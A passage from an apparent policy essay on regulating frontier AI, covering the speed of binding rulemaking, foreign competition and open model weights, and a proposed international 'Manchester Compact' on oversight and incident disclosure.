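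Letting a regulator update the rules helps, but Khan points out that binding rules take longer to change than voluntary ones. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and explain its decision. That process protects the public from a regulator too close to the companies and gives companies time to plan, but it is slow. The comment period alone for NIST's voluntary draft on uplift lasts 90 days, which is the longest gap Amodei suggested between model generations. Congress could set lasting duties in law, such as reporting incidents and giving evaluators access, and let the regulator revise the tests more often.

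### Foreign competition

AI developers compete with foreign companies, whereas a railroad in Ohio that bought couplers did not risk losing its freight to a railroad in China. The Chinese company Z.ai has released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for anyone to download. CAISI tests such models, but an American regulator cannot recall copies already downloaded around the world.

Foreign competition is a weak argument against duties that slow a developer only a little, such as reporting incidents. The EU is using access to its market somewhat as the 1893 Act used access to the interstate rail network, so any developer that sells in Europe, including a Chinese one, has to meet the European rules. The argument is much stronger against a long wait imposed on American companies alone, because Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. The US has restricted exports of advanced chips to China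 since 2022, which may preserve some of the American lead and make a short wait less risky.

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the US and China, to seek an agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law.

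An international compact could reduce each country's fear of acting alone but, like the car builders' standards, it might be impossible to enforce. The American government may also resist, since CAISI's listed tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring US "dominance" of international standards. Even willing governments would need tests they all trusted. As a start, members of an international network of government AI institutes, meeting in San Diego in December 2025, reached what NIST calls a preliminary consensus on how to run automated tests.
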